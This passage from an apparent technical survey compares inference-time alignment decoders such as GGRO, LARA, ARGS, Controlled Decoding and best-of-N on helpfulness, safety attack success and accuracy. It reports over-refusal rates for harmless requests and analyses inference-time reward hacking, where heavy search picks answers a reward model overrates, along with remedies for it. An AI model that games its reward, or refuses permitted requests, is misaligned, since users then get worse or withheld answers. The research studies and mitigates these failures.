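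| GGRO | 26.2% | 8.75 | 54.0% | 59.4% | 8.11 | 44.6% |

GGRO's clearest gain was in safety on the 8B model. Sampling segments without gradient guidance raised attack success from 26% to 38% but lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by only about one point. Gradients therefore seem most useful when the frozen model rarely writes a good continuation on its own. On the 8B model, GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64 and 6.0% for the frozen model.

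Using gradients can also make answers worse. SEA, an earlier method that uses gradients to adjust token probabilities directly, often produced incoherent answers, and its helpfulness score on the 8B model was 7.34, lower than the frozen model's.

### LARA: helpfulness under a safety limit

A decoder that maximizes a single score may accept some harm in exchange for helpfulness. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), published in July 2026 in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, sets an explicit limit. It uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, and maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit τ. This is equivalent to steering with the combined score

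r − λ·c,

provided that λ, the price of harm, has the right value. (This λ is not a steering strength.) For a given λ, the best policy gives each whole answer a probability proportional to π0·exp((r − λc)/η). Its expected cost changes with λ at the rate −Var(c)/η, which is never positive. A higher price therefore never increases expected harm, and a binary search can find the lowest price that meets the limit.

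For example, suppose the frozen model writes two answers equally often. The harmful one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the other has a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0, and η is 0.5. With λ = 0, the steered model writes the harmful answer 77% of the time. Limiting the harmful answer to 10% requires a λ of about 1.7, which gives an expected reward of 0.46. Raising λ to 3 nearly eliminates the harmful answer but lowers the expected reward to about 0.40.

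The estimates of λ used 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled answers each. For Llama-3.2-3B, a cost limit of −4.0 required a λ of about 0.6, a limit of −4.5 required 17.4, and no λ could achieve −5.0. The limit applies to the average cost, so rare but severe failures can remain. Token-level decoders may exceed the limit even on average, because they only approximate the best policy over whole answers.

The combined score works with any decoder, so the researchers used it to compare best-of-20, ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q on 1,024 safety-related prompts. Best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among these decoders. The trained graders scored it as more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under the same kind of safety limit, did best overall. The same graders scored all three token-level decoders as less helpful than the unsteered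 model, but also less harmful. CD-Q was the most harmless of the three, and GPT-4o-mini also rated it best.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-20 barely changed with λ. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini tending to merge helpfulness and harmlessness. Another possibility is that the trained graders score text partly the same way as the models that steered it, so their scores change when an outside judge's do not.

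### Why the rankings disagree

Controlled Decoding and ARGS swap places from one paper to another.

| Tests | Version of Controlled Decoding | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Rashid and colleagues, summaries | CD-FUDGE | ARGS, 1.57 to 0.32 |
| *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, dialogue with Qwen3-8B | Network reading the language model's internal state | ARGS, 3.23 to 3.09 |
| *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* | CD-Q, scoring the whole vocabulary at once | Controlled Decoding |
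| The Transfer Q* experiments | No trained value network | Controlled Decoding |

Controlled Decoding and ARGS can be compared indirectly through Transfer Q*, which won or tied fewer comparisons with Controlled Decoding than with ARGS on the frozen model. The LARA paper uses its own implementation of CD-Q because no public code was available, so these papers are comparing different programs under the same name.

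The LARA paper attributes CD-Q's lead to its training target, because CD-Q estimates future reward while ARGS and PARGS score prefixes in less principled ways. By that argument, CD-FUDGE should also beat ARGS, but Rashid and colleagues did not find that it did. The quality of the trained network probably matters more than the training target. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Controlled Decoding gave no improvement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while ARGS raised the average reward in dialogue from −0.24 to 1.87. But in the tests of Evolutionary Guided Decoding, CD-FUDGE won 64.9% of comparisons with the unsteered Llama-3-8B.

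Tuning a method can change its results as much as switching to another method. When Rashid and colleagues varied the steering strength and the number of candidate tokens for PARGS on summaries, its average reward ranged from −0.02 to 3.88. In their main comparison on the same task, the best and worst methods differed by only 2.5 points. The LARA tests used a steering weight of 2 for ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, although the three methods' scores may have quite different scales. Steering too hard could explain some of the helpfulness these methods lost.

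The reward model matters too. In the GGRO tests on the 8B model, best-of-64 cut attack success by about 20 points and ARGS improved MMLU-Pro accuracy. On the 3B model, best-of-64 cut attack success by only two points and ARGS lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy. The language model and the reward model changed together, so the tests cannot separate their effects. Small samples also add noise. With 100 comparisons, a win rate of 55% is only one standard error above an even split.

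Each paper also tests its own contribution, so none of these is a fully independent benchmark. LARA comes closest, because its contribution is a score that every decoder in the comparison can use.

### When best-of-N should win or lose

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a reason to expect best-of-N to fail on long answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) considers a simple model in which tokens are independent and an answer's reward is the average of its tokens' rewards, each between 0 and 1. Long answers then nearly all have about the same reward, just as long runs of coin tosses nearly all come out close to half heads. The chance that an answer of m tokens beats the average by ε is at most

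exp(−2mε²),

so best-of-N needs roughly exp(2mε²) samples or more to find one. Suppose half of all tokens have a reward of 1 and the rest 0. To raise the average from 0.5 to 0.75 in a 100-token answer, best-of-N needs at least about 270,000 answers. A decoder that draws two candidates for every token and keeps the better one reaches 0.75 on average with only 200 draws, and it needs just two candidates per token however long the answer is.

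Real text differs from this simple model, as the paper acknowledges. An answer's quality can depend largely on a few choices, such as how to solve a problem or whether to refuse a request. If 20% of the frozen model's answers use a good approach, best-of-10 samples at least one such answer 89% of the time, regardless of length. The simple model also assumes exact scores for single tokens, which no decoder has for helpfulness. Best-of-N needs only a score for each complete answer.

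This distinction fits the results for Controlled Decoding. Its blockwise version with six candidates matched best-of-50 when the reward was length, which does add up token by token. It fell short of best-of-N on helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N should also do worse when good answers are very rare. If only 1% of samples are acceptable, a set of 64 will contain no acceptable answer about half the time, which may explain why GGRO did better against prefilling attacks.

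The choice of measure also affects the theoretical results. Earlier analyses used expected true reward and concluded that best-of-N was suboptimal. Sriraman and Block use win rate and prove that the rival methods, not best-of-N, are suboptimal on that measure.

### Over-optimizing the reward model

More search finds answers that the reward model scores higher, but too much of it can make the answers worse. Suppose 99% of the frozen model's answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The other 1% are worthless, but the reward model ranks them above all the others.

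| N | Chance of returning a worthless answer | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

With few samples, best-of-N mostly benefits from choosing among ordinary answers, but beyond about ten it increasingly picks answers that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this rise and fall in quality is inevitable for a broad class of decoding methods that includes best-of-N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also describes over-optimization as a known weakness of best-of-N as N grows.

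Experiments show the same pattern. In the GGRO experiments on MMLU-Pro questions, the accuracy of best-of-N peaked and then fell as N increased to 48, while its reward kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also finds a rise and fall, and notes that reward models favor certain formatting and surface patterns that don't necessarily make an answer more correct. Token-level steering has a similar limit. For PARGS with ten candidates, raising the steering strength from 2.0 to 2.5 lowered the average reward from 3.88 to 2.65.

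GGRO's accuracy was still rising at the largest budget tested, eight refinements per segment. Its reward rose much less than best-of-N's, so it may not have optimized the reward enough to reach the point where accuracy falls.

One remedy for reward hacking is to search less aggressively. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this hedging and gives an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing how aggressively to search. A developer needs a trustworthy measure of true quality to make that choice, because the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality peaks. Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N that provably removes reward hacking while keeping the best possible win rate.

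Soft best-of-n, from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, draws one of n answers with probability proportional to exp(r/η), where r is the answer's reward, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. As n grows, its output approaches the best policy under a KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of that policy from the method's output is at most sinh²(1/(2η))/n. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes 14 samples at η = 0.5 but about 55,000 at η = 0.1, so the method approximates the best policy well only when the reward steers the model gently. Errors in the reward model also affect the output, although a larger η reduces their influence.

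Another approach is to limit the reward itself. If rewards lie between 0 and B, steering over whole answers can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(B/η), so the KL divergence from the frozen model cannot exceed B/η. A plain cap has a drawback, because it makes all answers above the cap look equally good. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* instead replaces the score r with

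B · σ( α·(r − m) ),

where σ is the logistic function and α sets how sharply the reward rises around a threshold m. The paper proves that the best bounded reward is a hard threshold, which gives B to answers above m and 0 to those below it. The right m for a prompt equals the expected original reward of the model steered in this way, and the researchers estimate it from ten samples. The smooth formula is a less brittle version of this rule.

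On a set of Reddit questions with Qwen3-8B, Controlled Decoding scored 3.10 with the original reward, 2.96 with a plain cap and 3.37 with the reshaped reward. The frozen model alone scored 2.95. The reward model that steered decoding also produced these scores. In a separate check, GPT-4 rated responses generated with the reshaped reward at least as good as those generated with the original 59% to 75% of the time, across six comparisons covering ARGS and Controlled Decoding.
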